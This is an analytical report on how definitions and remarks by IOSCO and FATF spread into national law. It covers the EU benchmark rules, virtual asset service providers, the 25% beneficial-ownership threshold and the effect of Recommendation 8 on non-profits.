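IOSCO presented its principles as recommended practices and wanted providers to apply them in proportion to the size and risks of each benchmark. For example, a provider with too few staff to separate its reporting lines could explain this and describe its other safeguards. Each provider was to publish an annual statement on how far it complied. IOSCO turned down requests to exclude small and custom-made benchmarks because it expected proportionate application to spare their providers unnecessary work.

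IOSCO could use a broad definition because being covered by it had few consequences. In 2013, most IOSCO members did not regulate benchmark providers, and IOSCO left them to decide whether regulation was needed.

The EU attached legal obligations to the definition. From 1 January 2018, subject to transitional periods, a benchmark provider in the EU had to be authorised or registered by a national regulator. Banks, insurers, funds and other supervised firms could use only benchmarks covered by the register of the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator. For most breaches, member states had to set the maximum fine for a company at no less than €1 million or 10% of its annual turnover, whichever was higher. The same rule applied to banks and funds that used a benchmark they were not allowed to use.

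The legislators did try to preserve proportionality by sorting benchmarks into three classes: critical ones such as Euribor, the main euro interest rate benchmark; significant ones, mainly those behind at least €50 billion of contracts and funds; and non-significant ones. Providers of non-significant benchmarks could skip some requirements if they published an explanation, much as IOSCO had suggested. But their regulator reviewed the explanation and could demand changes, and the providers still had to register.

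The EU regulation also let providers outside the EU gain recognition by applying IOSCO's principles, if a regulator judged this equivalent to complying with the regulation. Its preamble identifies the principles by the date IOSCO agreed them, which suggests a static reference, meaning one that does not include later revisions.

### Who was caught

When the European Commission proposed changes to the regulation on 17 October 2023, it acknowledged that the scope was extremely broad. Nearly 90% of the providers authorised or registered in the EU offered only non-significant benchmarks, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *European Commission publishes proposal for EU BMR review* (2023).

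The figures for foreign providers were worse. Only 5% of those the Commission had identified had obtained a licence. There were three ways to get one, and each was difficult:

- **Equivalence** required the Commission to decide that the provider's home country had binding and properly enforced rules like the EU's. Few countries had any.
- **Recognition** required the provider to meet nearly all of the EU's requirements, or apply IOSCO's principles to the same effect, and to appoint a legal representative in the EU.
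- **Endorsement** required a firm in the EU to take full responsibility for the foreign benchmark.

A benchmark provider in Asia or America may have earned too little from European users to justify complying with the EU rules. If it had stayed out, European funds and banks would have suffered most, because they would have lost access to benchmarks that their competitors elsewhere could still use.

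The EU repeatedly postponed its ban on using unlicensed foreign benchmarks in new European contracts. The ban was due to start on 1 January 2020, but the EU extended the transition three times, eventually to the end of 2025 (Clifford Chance, *Changes to the EU Benchmarks Regulation*, 2023). The Commission made the last extension in 2023 because enforcing the rule would "pose a risk to financial stability" (ETF Stream, *European Commission to significantly reduce scope of BMR*). Protecting financial stability was the law's main purpose. The UK, which kept the regulation when it left the EU, has moved its own deadline to the end of 2030.

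Companies that trade with countries whose governments restrict currency exchange often protect themselves with contracts that settle against a local exchange rate benchmark. They would have lost this protection if the benchmark's provider had no reason to seek a European licence. In 2021 the EU gave the Commission the power to exempt such benchmarks, an early admission that the general definition was too broad.

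### The 2025 amendment

The EU corrected the law with *Regulation (EU) 2025/914*, which the Parliament and Council adopted on 7 May 2025. It entered into force on 8 June 2025 and has applied since 1 January 2026. According to its preamble, detailed requirements had put a burden on providers of smaller benchmarks that was disproportionate to the law's aim of protecting financial stability. The Commission had also presented its proposal as part of a wider effort to reduce reporting by European companies, especially small ones, so a general political push against red tape probably helped.

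Most of the regulation now applies only to critical and significant benchmarks and to two kinds of climate benchmark with official EU labels. Separate rules still cover some commodity benchmarks. A benchmark becomes significant when contracts and funds worth at least €50 billion use it, and its provider must then notify its regulator. Regulators can also designate a smaller benchmark as significant if it has few substitutes and its failure would do serious damage. A European provider can ask for this designation if contracts and funds worth at least €20 billion use its benchmark, but must then wait four years before asking to leave. Some providers may want the designation because a licence reassures customers.

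Before the amendment, a European bank or fund had to check that a benchmark had a licence. Now it can generally use one unless a regulator has published a notice against it, though the climate labels still require registration. Recognition was meant to be a temporary route for foreign providers until the Commission approved their countries' laws. The amendment made it permanent because the Commission had approved so few.

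The version of the law in force since January 2026 keeps the 2016 definition of "benchmark" but adds a paragraph to the article on scope that limits which benchmarks have to comply. The only related definition the EU deleted was that of a "non-significant benchmark", which was no longer needed. Rewriting the definition of "benchmark" would have been riskier, because EU consumer credit and mortgage laws also refer to it.

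### Was the broad definition a mistake?

The legislators had several reasons to define benchmarks broadly in 2016. Anyone who designs a benchmark exercises some discretion and may have a conflict of interest, so benchmarks other than LIBOR could also be manipulated. A law limited to the important benchmarks of 2016 might have missed those that became important later, and a provider might have designed its products to stay outside a narrower definition. The legislators also worried that IOSCO's principles were flexible enough for each member state to apply them differently, which could make a benchmark that was legal in one country unusable in another.

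One argument against regulating so many benchmarks is that LIBOR relied on private estimates from banks that stood to gain from the result, while many of the indices the EU regulated are calculated from public prices. The regulation relaxed some duties for benchmarks based on exchange data but still required registration. The legislators also acknowledged in the preamble that users can replace a non-significant benchmark more easily, so its failure does less damage.

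The best argument for covering small benchmarks is that they may grow, but this is a better reason to monitor them than to license them. The 2025 amendment gets most of the benefit of broad coverage by making providers report when use of their benchmarks crosses the €50 billion threshold. Its weakness is that providers may not know how much their benchmarks are used. The 2016 law had to exempt providers who were unaware that their benchmarks were used at all. The Commission must report by the end of 2028 on whether the threshold is adequate.

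### An earlier case: credit ratings

IOSCO had been through a similar process with credit rating agencies, the firms that grade how likely borrowers are to repay. It published a voluntary code of conduct for them in December 2004. In 2006 the Commission decided to rely largely on the code instead of legislating, and European securities regulators reported that the agencies mostly followed it. The agencies nevertheless gave top grades to mortgage securities that collapsed in the financial crisis. In 2009 the EU adopted a regulation that required agencies to register and gave supervisors powers to enforce its rules.

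The EU defines a "credit rating" much as IOSCO does, as an opinion on creditworthiness that uses "an established and defined ranking system". The EU also excluded consumer credit scores and private ratings, which only the customer who ordered them sees. This definition has not needed fixing the way "benchmark" did, probably because only a few dozen firms in Europe produce such ratings, whereas almost anyone can publish an index.

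The United States adopted a practice from IOSCO's code for credit rating agencies, but not the code's definition of a credit rating. Congress wrote its own definition in a 2006 statute and gave the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) power to make rules for registered agencies. In 2008 IOSCO revised its code to stop analysts from advising on the design of the structured products they rate. The SEC then adopted a rule in February 2009 barring an agency from rating a product if the agency has advised on how to structure it. Karmel and Kelly include rating agencies among their four examples of soft law hardening in securities regulation.

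IOSCO's definitions have entered American law more directly in securities disclosure. In 1999 the SEC rewrote Form 20-F, which foreign companies use to register their shares and file annual reports, to follow IOSCO's 1998 disclosure standards. The SEC adopted IOSCO's terms, including "beneficial owner" and "affiliate", by agency rule alone.

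## How did FATF's term "virtual asset service provider" spread?

FATF's term "virtual asset service provider" (VASP) refers to cryptocurrency exchanges and similar businesses. Many countries now regulate these businesses under their money-laundering laws, but they use different names for them and differ on which ones they cover. The SEC, by contrast, kept IOSCO's words when it adopted IOSCO's disclosure terms. FATF has published regular counts since 2020, so the spread of its term is unusually well documented, though the figures need careful reading.

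### What FATF defined

In October 2018 FATF added definitions of "virtual asset" and "virtual asset service provider" to the glossary of its Recommendations. It defined a virtual asset as value in digital form that people can trade or transfer electronically and use to pay or invest. The definition excludes digital versions of official currencies, as well as securities and other financial assets that the Recommendations already cover.

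A VASP is a person or company that does at least one of these things as a business, for or on behalf of someone else:

1. exchanges virtual assets for official currencies
2. exchanges virtual assets for one another
3. transfers virtual assets
4. keeps or administers virtual assets, or the instruments that give control over them
5. takes part in, or provides, financial services connected with an issuer's offer or sale of a virtual asset

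Someone who trades bitcoin with their own savings is not a VASP, because they have no customer. A bank that sells bitcoin is not one either, because the Recommendations already cover banks.

FATF set out the duties in June 2019, in an Interpretive Note to Recommendation 15, which deals with new technologies. Countries should license or register VASPs, supervise them and punish those that break the rules. VASPs should check who their customers are, including one-off customers whose transactions exceed 1,000 dollars or euros, and report suspicious transactions. A country may ban VASPs instead, but then it has to enforce the ban. In October 2019, a year after adopting the definition, FATF updated the methodology its evaluators use, which let them grade countries on how they applied it.

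The Interpretive Note also extended FATF's rule on wire transfers to virtual assets. The industry calls this the "Travel Rule" because customer information must travel with the money. If Ana uses an exchange in Lisbon to send bitcoin to Ben, who uses one in Seoul, the Lisbon exchange must verify Ana's details, collect Ben's name and account number, and send all of this to the Seoul exchange immediately and securely. The Seoul exchange must verify Ben's details and keep the record.

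The rule therefore depends on the definition applying at both ends of the transfer. If Ben keeps his bitcoin in a wallet on his own phone, there is no second VASP to receive the information. If his exchange is in a country without the rule, Ana's exchange may be sending her personal details to a firm with no duty to ask for them. VASPs called this second problem the "sunrise issue", and it lasts until every country has adopted the rule.

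### One business, many names

FATF (2020) reviewed the new standard after a year, using answers from 38 of its own members and 16 members of its regional bodies. Of these 54 jurisdictions, 32 had begun regulating VASPs and three had banned them. The jurisdictions used at least eleven different terms for the businesses, and FATF saw no sign of a common vocabulary. It had partly expected this, since in the Interpretive Note it asks supervisors to help one another whatever the "differences in the nomenclature".

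Four laws show how far the wording can vary.

| Law | Term | What it adds to FATF's definition | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), 2023 | Crypto-asset service provider | Advice and portfolio management | Assets that do not use a distributed ledger or similar technology; unique tokens |
| UK money-laundering regulations, as amended in 2019 | Cryptoasset exchange provider; custodian wallet provider | Crypto cash machines, by name; issuers that sell their own tokens | Transfers as a separate activity; services to token issuers that involve no exchange |
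| Indian government notice, March 2023 | No name, only a list of activities | Most non-fungible tokens | Nothing of substance |
| US Bank Secrecy Act regulations | Money transmitter, a type of money services business | Any "value that substitutes for currency" | Custody and token-sale services that involve no transmission |

The EU had legislated before FATF defined its term. A May 2018 directive covered firms that exchange virtual currencies for official ones and firms that hold customers' keys, but not firms that only swap one virtual currency for another. MiCA replaced these two narrow categories with ten services, and its rules for service providers have applied since 30 December 2024. Most of the ten are finer divisions of FATF's five activities. The EU's money-laundering law uses MiCA's term but excludes firms that only give advice.

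Under FATF's definition, a firm is a VASP because of what it does, and the duty to get a licence follows. MiCA also makes permission to operate part of its definition of a crypto-asset service provider, so an exchange operating illegally is not, strictly, a crypto-asset service provider. MiCA covers such exchanges with a separate ban on offering the services without permission.

India came closest to copying FATF. Its notice lists the five activities almost word for word and repeats a slip in the original, which refers to exchange between "one or more forms" of virtual asset, although an exchange needs at least two. But India applied the list to "virtual digital assets", a term from its income tax law that includes most non-fungible tokens, the unique digital items that people often buy as collectibles.

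The United States did not need a new term because FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, had announced in 2013 that its existing rules on money transmitters covered virtual currency exchanges. FATF rated the United States largely compliant in 2020, the United Kingdom in 2022 and India in 2024, so its evaluators evidently accept very different wording if the law covers roughly the right businesses.

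Parts of the definition were unclear from the start. In the 2020 review, governments asked what safekeeping included, which services to token issuers counted, and what "transfer" covered that the other four activities did not. FATF decided that it did not need to amend the standard, and the list of five activities has not changed since 2018. Instead, it promised guidance, which it issued in 2021. The guidance is broad. For example, it treats actively facilitating one of the five activities as conducting it. The Basel Committee similarly used an FAQ to settle what its capital rules meant. Issuing guidance is quicker than amending the standard, but it gives countries that copied the 2018 text no new wording to adopt, and their courts may not read the old wording as broadly as FATF does.

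### How many countries have applied it

The best evidence is FATF's seventh update, of July 2026, which combines a survey with grades from FATF's peer reviews. FATF (2026) surveyed its global network of 205 jurisdictions between February and June, and 147 answered. They reported on themselves, and nobody checked their answers. By April 2026, the peer reviews had graded 149 jurisdictions on Recommendation 15. One was compliant (the Bahamas), 51 largely compliant, 64 partially compliant and 33 non-compliant.

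| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review: compliant or largely compliant | 25 of 98 (26%) | 33 of 130 (25%) | 41 of 138 (30%) | 52 of 149 (35%) |
| Survey: has assessed the risks of virtual assets | 99 of 151 (66%) | 105 of 147 (71%) | 124 of 163 (76%) | 124 of 145 (86%) |
| Survey: has passed a Travel Rule law | 35 of 90 (39%) | 65 of 94 (69%) | 85 of 117 (73%) | 91 of 109 (83%) |
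| Survey: bans VASPs, wholly or partly | 16 of 151 (11%) | 20 of 147 (14%) | 33 of 163 (20%) | 33 of 144 (23%) |
| Survey: has licensed or registered a VASP | Not given | 69 of 94 (73%) | 76 of 117 (65%) | 76 of 130 (58%) |

The survey's percentages can be misleading because the number of jurisdictions answering each question changes. Between 2025 and 2026, the number of jurisdictions that had assessed the risks stayed at 124, the number with a ban stayed at 33 and the number that had licensed a VASP stayed at 76. Yet one of the percentages rose by ten points, another rose by three and the last fell by seven. FATF also skips questions that do not apply to a respondent. For instance, a government that has not decided whether to regulate VASPs is not asked the Travel Rule questions, so the jurisdictions that answer them are more advanced than the world as a whole.

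The number of jurisdictions with a Travel Rule law rose by 56 between 2023 and 2026, while the number answering the survey rose by only 19, so the extra respondents cannot account for all of the growth. But 83% overstates the coverage. If the 58 jurisdictions that did not answer have made no progress, as FATF assumes, then 91 of 205 have the rule, or 44%. Another 21 ban VASPs and so have little use for it.

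The survey and the peer reviews also give different results. In the survey, 95 of 130 jurisdictions (73%) said they required VASPs to get a licence or register. In the peer reviews, only 59 of 149 (40%) met or mostly met the criterion on licensing. The gap is wider for risk assessment, at 86% in the survey against 48 of 149 (32%) in the reviews. FATF attributes the difference to timing, method and inconsistent answers, all plausible explanations. A peer review may be several years old, and it grades the quality of a law, whereas the survey mostly asks whether there is one. The peer review criterion on risk also requires a country to act on its assessment as well as write it. The groups differ too, because the survey's licensing question excludes countries that ban VASPs entirely.

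Belgium, for example, told FATF in 2026 that it had assessed the risks, required licences and enacted the Travel Rule, yet its latest grade, from 2025, is non-compliant. Austria and Italy, which are under the same EU regulation, were graded largely compliant in 2026. Timing probably explains some of the difference, since MiCA's licensing rules were very new when Belgium got its grade. The survey is more up to date on whether countries have put the definition into law, but the reviews are better evidence of whether those laws do what FATF asked. The reviews show that about a third of countries have met FATF's requirements in over seven years.

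Neither source contains much information about how countries apply their laws in practice. Of the 91 jurisdictions with a Travel Rule law, 55 had taken no supervisory or enforcement action under it. The summary of FATF's update describes this as "almost half", but the count in the body comes to 60%. Many of the laws are recent, and supervisors may be helping firms comply before penalizing them. Still, a Travel Rule that a supervisor never enforces is close to mock compliance, and a firm in a stricter country cannot tell whether its counterparty's law is enforced.

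Bans pose a similar problem. They are the simplest way to adopt the term, since a country need only name the businesses and forbid them. China and Egypt were both graded largely compliant this way. But only six of the 33 jurisdictions with full or partial bans have that grade, and 11 have no grade yet. Partial bans often forbid people to pay with virtual assets but let them trade or invest. Of the 21 jurisdictions with full bans, 16 reported acting against illegal VASPs, up from 9 of 17 a year earlier.

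### Decentralised finance

FATF's definition of a VASP is hard to apply to decentralised finance, or DeFi. DeFi covers trading, lending and other financial services that run on smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that execute automatically. FATF defined a VASP as a person who carries out certain activities for someone else, and in DeFi it can be difficult to identify that person.

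In a hypothetical exchange, people swap one token for another against a shared pool. A developer wrote the smart contract that carries out the swaps, holders of a "governance token" vote on its fees, and a company runs the website most customers use to reach it. The smart contract is not a person, and the customers trade for themselves, so the possible service providers are the developer, the voters and the company, though they might never handle a customer's money.

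FATF's answer, in its 2021 guidance, was that the term covers anyone with "control or sufficient influence" over the arrangement. The second half of that phrase appears nowhere in the 2018 definition. FATF's *Targeted Report on Regulatory Challenges from Decentralised Finance (DeFi)* (2026) applies the test to three kinds of arrangement:

- **Centralised** arrangements have controllers whom the authorities can identify. FATF's standards apply.
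- **Centralised arrangements with hidden controllers** have someone in charge, but pseudonyms or other obstacles conceal who it is. The standards apply here too, but where a country cannot enforce them, FATF advises treating the arrangement as unregulated for practical purposes.
- **Truly decentralised** arrangements have no one in control. The standards do not apply.

In the imaginary exchange, the company would probably be a VASP if its website actively helps customers to trade, but not if it only displays prices. The developer would count if they could still change the program or profited from it, and a voter would count if they held enough tokens to decide the outcome. The preamble to MiCA similarly excludes services that run in a fully decentralised way without any intermediary, but it does not define "fully decentralised".

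The argument for a control test is that "decentralised" is often a marketing claim. A definition that exempted anything run by a smart contract would have exempted Forsage, which its founders marketed as an investment platform running on smart contracts and which American prosecutors say was a pyramid scheme. The founders controlled the accounts that earned the most, and part of the code sent investors' money straight to the founders.

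The objection to the test is that few authorities can carry out the investigation needed to decide whether the definition applies. Control may depend on who owns the governance tokens, and owners use pseudonyms. Control can also change quickly, because an attacker can borrow enough tokens to win a vote and then rewrite the program. FATF lists indicators of control but lets each country choose its own criteria, so the same arrangement might be a VASP in one country but not in another.

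Of 142 jurisdictions in the survey, 44 told FATF that their measures against money laundering applied to DeFi, but only four required a licence or registration and only two had granted one. One jurisdiction had taken enforcement action. FATF attributes these low numbers partly to imprecise use of the term "DeFi arrangement", although its own standards still do not define DeFi.

Some of the 132 jurisdictions that had found no DeFi arrangement covered by the standards may have none. The market is small, an estimated 4–6% of all virtual assets, and a dozen programs hold over 60% of the money in it. But this does not explain the result in large financial centres, and the sums are big enough to attract serious criminals. In April 2026, hackers whom investigators linked to North Korea stole about $285 million from one DeFi platform and $292 million from another.

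### Offshore providers

Even an ordinary exchange with a known owner can avoid the obligations of a VASP by choosing where to incorporate. FATF says a company should, at a minimum, be licensed or registered in the jurisdiction where it was created. Countries may, but need not, require the same of foreign VASPs that serve their residents.

In 2026, 50 of 114 jurisdictions told FATF that they applied only the minimum. Another 39 also required some foreign providers to register, and the remaining 25 gave other answers. FATF's *Understanding and Mitigating the Risks of Off-shore Virtual Asset Service Providers* (2026) acknowledges that this flexibility has led to different national rules, which firms exploit. Unlike with DeFi, everyone agrees that these firms are VASPs, but it is unclear which jurisdiction is responsible for them.

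India requires any virtual asset service provider (VASP) that serves people in India to register, wherever the firm is based. But foreign exchanges still sign up Indian customers with few identity checks, take deposits through Indian payment systems and pay out through registered local firms. In Spain, investigators asked local VASPs about certain customers, and the VASPs said a foreign branch served them. The supposed branch was an independent data-processing company without a VASP licence, and it disputed the Spanish authorities' right to ask.

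Applying a law to firms incorporated abroad works if the country can punish them. The Seychelles company behind OKX, one of the largest exchanges, officially blocked American customers, but its staff coached some of them to give false details. In February 2025 it pleaded guilty in the United States to running an unlicensed money-transmitting business and agreed to pay more than $504 million. Few countries have that leverage, so most depend on the country of incorporation to act. Seychelles now licenses VASPs itself, and in 2026 it was rated largely compliant.

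The British Virgin Islands has the same good grade for its law, but it is on FATF's grey list, and its action plan includes better supervision of VASPs. FATF decided at its plenary of 28–30 October 2026 to begin targeted reviews of places with significant virtual asset activity, according to 品傳媒's *FATF啟動虛擬資產重點審查 2027年6月起公布結果、灰名單減至18國* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. FATF has not named the places or published its selection criteria, and it plans to release results in June and October 2027.

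## What happens when an example or a passing claim becomes a rule?

FATF wrote its definition of a VASP for countries to adopt. Two other pieces of its wording have shaped national law, although FATF wrote neither as a rule. One is a percentage it gave as an example of how to find a company's real owners. The other is a remark that non-profit organisations are "particularly vulnerable" to abuse by people who finance terrorism.

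### The 25% example

Criminals can hide behind companies, so money-laundering laws require banks to identify the people behind a corporate customer. FATF calls such a person a "beneficial owner", defined as the human being who ultimately owns or controls the customer, or for whom someone else carries out a transaction. If Maria owns a holding company that owns a shipping firm, the holding company is the firm's legal owner and Maria is its beneficial owner.

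FATF's definition of a beneficial owner doesn't include a percentage. In its 2012 Recommendations, FATF told banks to look first for anyone with a "controlling ownership interest", and added in a footnote that this depends on how the company is structured. As an example, it said a bank might use a threshold, such as owning more than a certain percentage of the company, and it gave 25% as an example of that percentage. Tax Justice Network, a campaign group that opposes financial secrecy, calls the 25% figure an "example within an example".

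If nobody meets the ownership test, the bank should look for someone who controls the company by other means. If it still finds nobody, it records the name of a senior manager. FATF specifies that this does not make the manager a beneficial owner.

### Where the number came from

The EU chose its 25% threshold more than six years before FATF published the 2012 footnote. In June 2004, the European Commission proposed a new money-laundering directive to bring EU law into line with FATF's 2003 Recommendations. The Commission wanted a precise definition of the beneficial owner, and its *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2004) put the threshold at 10% of a company's shares or votes.

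The Parliament raised the figure to 25% in May 2005 after reaching an agreement with the Council, according to Parltrack's *2004/0137(COD) Money laundering*, a record of the directive's passage. The legislators were unsure enough to order a report on lowering it to 20%. The final text set the threshold for beneficial ownership at 25% plus one share for companies and 25% or more for trusts and foundations, so someone with exactly 25% counted as a beneficial owner of a trust but not of a company.

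The Commission delivered its report in April 2012, two months after FATF adopted the new Recommendations. An outside study had surveyed national authorities and the firms and professions affected. Many of them opposed a lower threshold because they expected higher costs and little benefit. Their opposition was predictable, since some of them would have had to do the extra checks. The Commission had received no further evidence for a change.

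The 2012 footnote therefore cannot explain the EU's original choice. FATF may have been describing what large members already did. But the footnote made a compromise between European legislators look like an international norm, and that made the compromise easier to defend later.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2015/849* softened the wording slightly, making 25% plus one share "an indication of direct ownership". Not all national laws followed. *Beneficial owners*, a page from Luxembourg's financial intelligence unit (CRF), gives a definition in the 2005 style, under which more than 25% is "considered sufficient".

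The United States adopted the same threshold in 2016. FinCEN's *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016) required banks and several other kinds of financial firm to identify anyone who owned 25% or more of a corporate customer's equity. They also had to identify one person with significant responsibility for running the customer, whether or not anyone met the ownership test. FinCEN rejected a 10% threshold as unduly burdensome, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN Finalizes Customer Due Diligence Rule for Legal Entity Customers*.

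### Five owners, none of them recorded

Five friends each own 20% of an import business and open a bank account for it. The bank applies a 25% ownership threshold, which none of them meets. It then checks whether any of them controls the business in another way, such as through shares with extra votes, a right to appoint most of the managers, or an agreement to vote together. If it finds nothing, it records the senior manager, who may be an employee with no shares. The bank has then followed the rules without recording any of the people who will receive the profits.

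Any threshold has some version of this problem. If a company has *n* equal shareholders, each owns 1/*n* of it, so none of them meets the threshold when 1/*n* is below it.

| Threshold | Most people who can meet it | Fewest equal shareholders with nobody meeting it |
|---|---|---|
| More than 25% | 3 | 4 |
| 25% or more | 4 | 5 |
| 20% or more | 5 | 6 |
| 10% or more | 10 | 11 |
| 5% or more | 20 | 21 |

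The first two rows differ by a single share, but the difference matters for an ordinary family firm in which two parents and two children each hold a quarter.

Tax Justice Network argues that a criminal can get around the threshold by teaming up with three others. This fairly describes the ownership test, though the criminal has to trust those three with real stakes. It is easier to use nominees, who hold shares on someone else's behalf. The law already covers that case, because someone who owns a company through five nominees ultimately owns all of it. But each nominee appears to hold only 20%, so the bank has less reason to ask about any of them.

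### Arguments over a lower figure

A fixed figure is easy to apply. Bank staff can check it without studying how a company makes its decisions, companies know whom to report, and inspectors can see whether the bank did its job. For the same reason, some AI laws count the computing operations used to train a model.

The burden of a low threshold falls mainly on banks and honest companies. The dispute peaked in 2022, when the two members of the European Parliament in charge of a new money-laundering law proposed cutting the threshold to 5%. The European fund managers' association and four banking associations warned them in a joint letter that anything below 25% would be "a departure from established international standards" (EFAMA, 2022). European firms would have to do more checks than competitors elsewhere, who would still use 25%.

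This was a weak reading of FATF's text. The associations quoted the footnote, including both its "e.g."s, and accepted that FATF does not mandate a figure. Their stronger point was that FATF had accepted 25% in its peer reviews. A government that picks 25% can expect FATF to accept it, while one that picks 10% has to justify the extra work to its banks. An example can therefore become the normal choice without anyone making it compulsory.

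FATF undercut the argument ten months later. Its *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership for Legal Persons*, published in March 2023, advised that a threshold "should not exceed a maximum of 25%", so a lower figure is consistent with FATF's standards. FATF suggested going lower where the risk is higher, for instance in oil and gas or public procurement, or where owners often use nominees and chains of companies across several countries. It also allowed different thresholds for different sectors. But the guidance is not binding, so a country that had already written 25% into law did not have to change it.

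The associations' better argument was that the definition of beneficial ownership is meant to identify who controls a company, and someone with a 5% stake usually doesn't. A small shareholder who does have control, through a veto or an informal arrangement, already counts under the second test. Recording every 5% holder would create "white noise" for banks and take staff away from the suspicious cases.

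That argument depends on banks and company registries being able to find control that does not show up in the shareholdings. FATF concedes in its guidance that informal control is harder to detect and will matter less in routine collection of ownership data. Tax Justice Network's *Proposed Amendments to the EU AML Package* (2022) makes the same point about registries. It argues that where people can set up thousands of companies online in a day, officials have neither the time nor the documents to work out who is really in charge, so they need a mechanical rule. The group prefers a rule under which anyone with at least one share or vote counts as a beneficial owner. The need for certainty therefore supports a fixed figure but doesn't settle which one.

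Other countries had already chosen lower thresholds. As of 2017, the Tax Justice Network listed Argentina at 20% and Bermuda at more than 10%. In pilot projects for mining, oil and gas companies, Burkina Faso and Ghana used no threshold, while Honduras, Tajikistan and the Kyrgyz Republic used 5%. The group also cited 5% for American listed companies and 3% for Swiss ones, but those are less relevant because they exist so that investors can see who is building up a large stake.

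Liberia's law covers the case of the five friends. If nobody meets its threshold, the company must name the people with its five largest stakes. Many other countries ask for a manager's name instead, according to *Beneficial ownership in law*, a briefing from Open Ownership, which advises governments on ownership registers. Open Ownership warns that the people named this way are not necessarily beneficial owners and says registers should mark them accordingly. Even so, Liberia's rule looks better than a lower threshold on its own, because it adds no work for companies that already have an identifiable owner and always identifies people with money in the business.

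### The EU keeps the number

European legislators have reconsidered the 25% threshold several times. After the 2012 review, a committee of the European Parliament backed 10% in early 2017, as the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU reported at the time. The 2018 directive kept 25%, and the proposal for 5% also failed.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), which applies from 10 July 2027, sets the threshold at "25 % or more" and binds firms directly, without national legislation. Four equal shareholders will all count, but none of five will. For types of company with a higher risk of money laundering, the Commission can set a lower threshold, which should be at most 15% unless the Commission finds a higher one more proportionate, and must always be below 25%. At 15%, a company would need at least seven equal shareholders for none to count.

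The regulation also requires firms to calculate indirect stakes by multiplying the percentages along each chain of companies and adding the results. Suppose Ben owns 40% of company A, which owns 50% of the customer, and 30% of company B, which owns 20% of the customer. His stake is 0.40 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.26, or 26%, which makes him a beneficial owner, although neither chain alone would.

This looks like lock-in, since the 25% threshold has outlasted the reasons given for it. The Commission first thought 10% was right, FATF never required 25%, and the legislators asked whether it was too high. But banks had built their customer checks around 25%, and the cost of changing those checks was an obstacle to each proposal to lower it. The EU's compromise does at least follow FATF's advice to match the threshold to the risk.

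### "Particularly vulnerable"

FATF's remark about non-profits was a response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Within months, FATF added terrorist financing to its mandate and wrote a separate standard for non-profits, now called Recommendation 8. It had some reason to worry, because the official American inquiry into the attacks found that al-Qaeda had raised substantial funds by infiltrating charities with weak oversight, mostly in the Gulf, and had run charities of its own.

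In Recommendation 8, FATF turned this into a general claim that non-profits are particularly vulnerable, and asked countries to ensure that terrorists could not misuse them. A legislator could cite that claim as a reason to control the whole sector, from large aid agencies to village sports clubs, even though a country cannot comply with or breach a claim of fact as it can a definition or a duty.

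The evidence for such broad controls was poor. *FATF's Recommendation 8*, a December 2023 commentary from the Royal United Services Institute, a British security think tank, refers to several assessments that found terrorist abuse infrequent, with few detected cases for the size of the sector. FATF's sentence was not necessarily false, since detected cases will understate the problem and a sector can be vulnerable even if terrorists rarely exploit it. But it was a bad basis for regulating the whole sector, because it did not show how often abuse occurs or which organisations are at risk.

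Governments responded with demanding licensing and registration rules and intrusive powers to investigate and audit. Some even gave charities the same duty as banks to report financial crime, although most charities, unlike banks, have no compliance department to do this work. Nigeria, for example, put non-profits on its list of organisations that had to apply financial crime rules.

In 2022, Nicaraguan legislation against money laundering and terrorist financing gave the state new powers to shut down organisations working on human rights and democracy. The government justified these powers as compliance with FATF's standards.

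Banks also did harm, without any new law aimed at charities. Under pressure from regulators to limit their exposure to terrorist financing, some banks closed the accounts of whole groups of customers they saw as risky, a practice known as de-risking. In the UK, Muslim charities and their leaders lost bank accounts over a decade.

### Why governments did more than FATF asked

van Broekhoven, Goswami and colleagues (2023), in *The Future of FATF Recommendation 8*, drew on 27 interviews with non-profits, bankers, officials and researchers, including people from FATF. Much of their explanation concerns the cost of a bad evaluation. They cite a 2021 working paper from the IMF, which found that payments into a country from the rest of the world fall by 7–10% after FATF grey-lists it. Credit rating agencies treat grey-listed countries as riskier, and companies that sell risk data to banks build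 FATF's ratings into their products.

A finance ministry therefore risked economic damage if it regulated charities too lightly, but faced no comparable penalty if it regulated them too heavily. The people who suffered from overregulation had little influence on the evaluation, and the sentence about vulnerability made heavy regulation look like the careful choice. Even a government with no hostility to charities could easily have ended up with rules that were far too strict.

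### The revisions of 2016 and 2023

Non-profits took almost ten years to trace their difficulties to FATF, according to RUSI. In 2013 they formed a global coalition to lobby it. FATF published a study of terrorist abuse in 2014 and a paper on good practice in 2015, both making clear that not all non-profits are high risk. In June 2016 it revised the standard to match, removing the claim that non-profits as a whole are particularly vulnerable. The list of amendments in FATF (2012) gives the aim as clarifying which "subset" of non-profits countries should supervise and monitor. The claim had been in the standard for about fifteen years, and for the last two, FATF's own research had contradicted the way governments were using it.

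The 2016 change did not end the misuse, which got worse in some places. In 2021 FATF began a project on the unintended consequences of its standards, and in October 2023 it revised Recommendation 8 again. It clarified that its definition of a non-profit depends on what an organisation does, and it excluded research and advocacy groups. It also rejected sector-wide blanket measures and said countries should not hold non-profits to the same reporting and compliance standards as banks. In February 2025 it changed its general rules to require countries to allow and encourage simpler measures wherever the risk is low.

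National law has changed much less. Nigerian campaigners did get non-profits taken off the list of organisations with financial crime duties before the 2023 revision. But the people van Broekhoven and colleagues interviewed generally agreed that the "ghost of R8" (Recommendation 8) would remain in national laws, regulations and institutions. This affected their view of a more radical proposal, that FATF abolish the recommendation and treat non-profits like any other legal entity. Abolition would end the special suspicion of non-profits internationally, but it might well be too late to make a difference within countries, which had already passed laws and set up offices to enforce them.

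Van Broekhoven and colleagues and RUSI both published within weeks of the 2023 wording, so neither could judge its effect. Their evidence covers the seven years after 2016 and consists mainly of interviews and individual cases. It does not include a count of how many countries amended their laws.

### The text or the government?

FATF's 2016 correction gives us a rough way to separate the effects of its sentence from what governments wanted anyway. If the sentence was the main cause of a law, removing it should have helped the law's opponents. This seems to have happened in Nigeria, where campaigners could argue that the international standard did not require the rules, and the government gave way. The sentence probably also contributed to de-risking by banks, but banks had sanctions to worry about too, and a bank that has closed a charity's account has little reason to reopen it.

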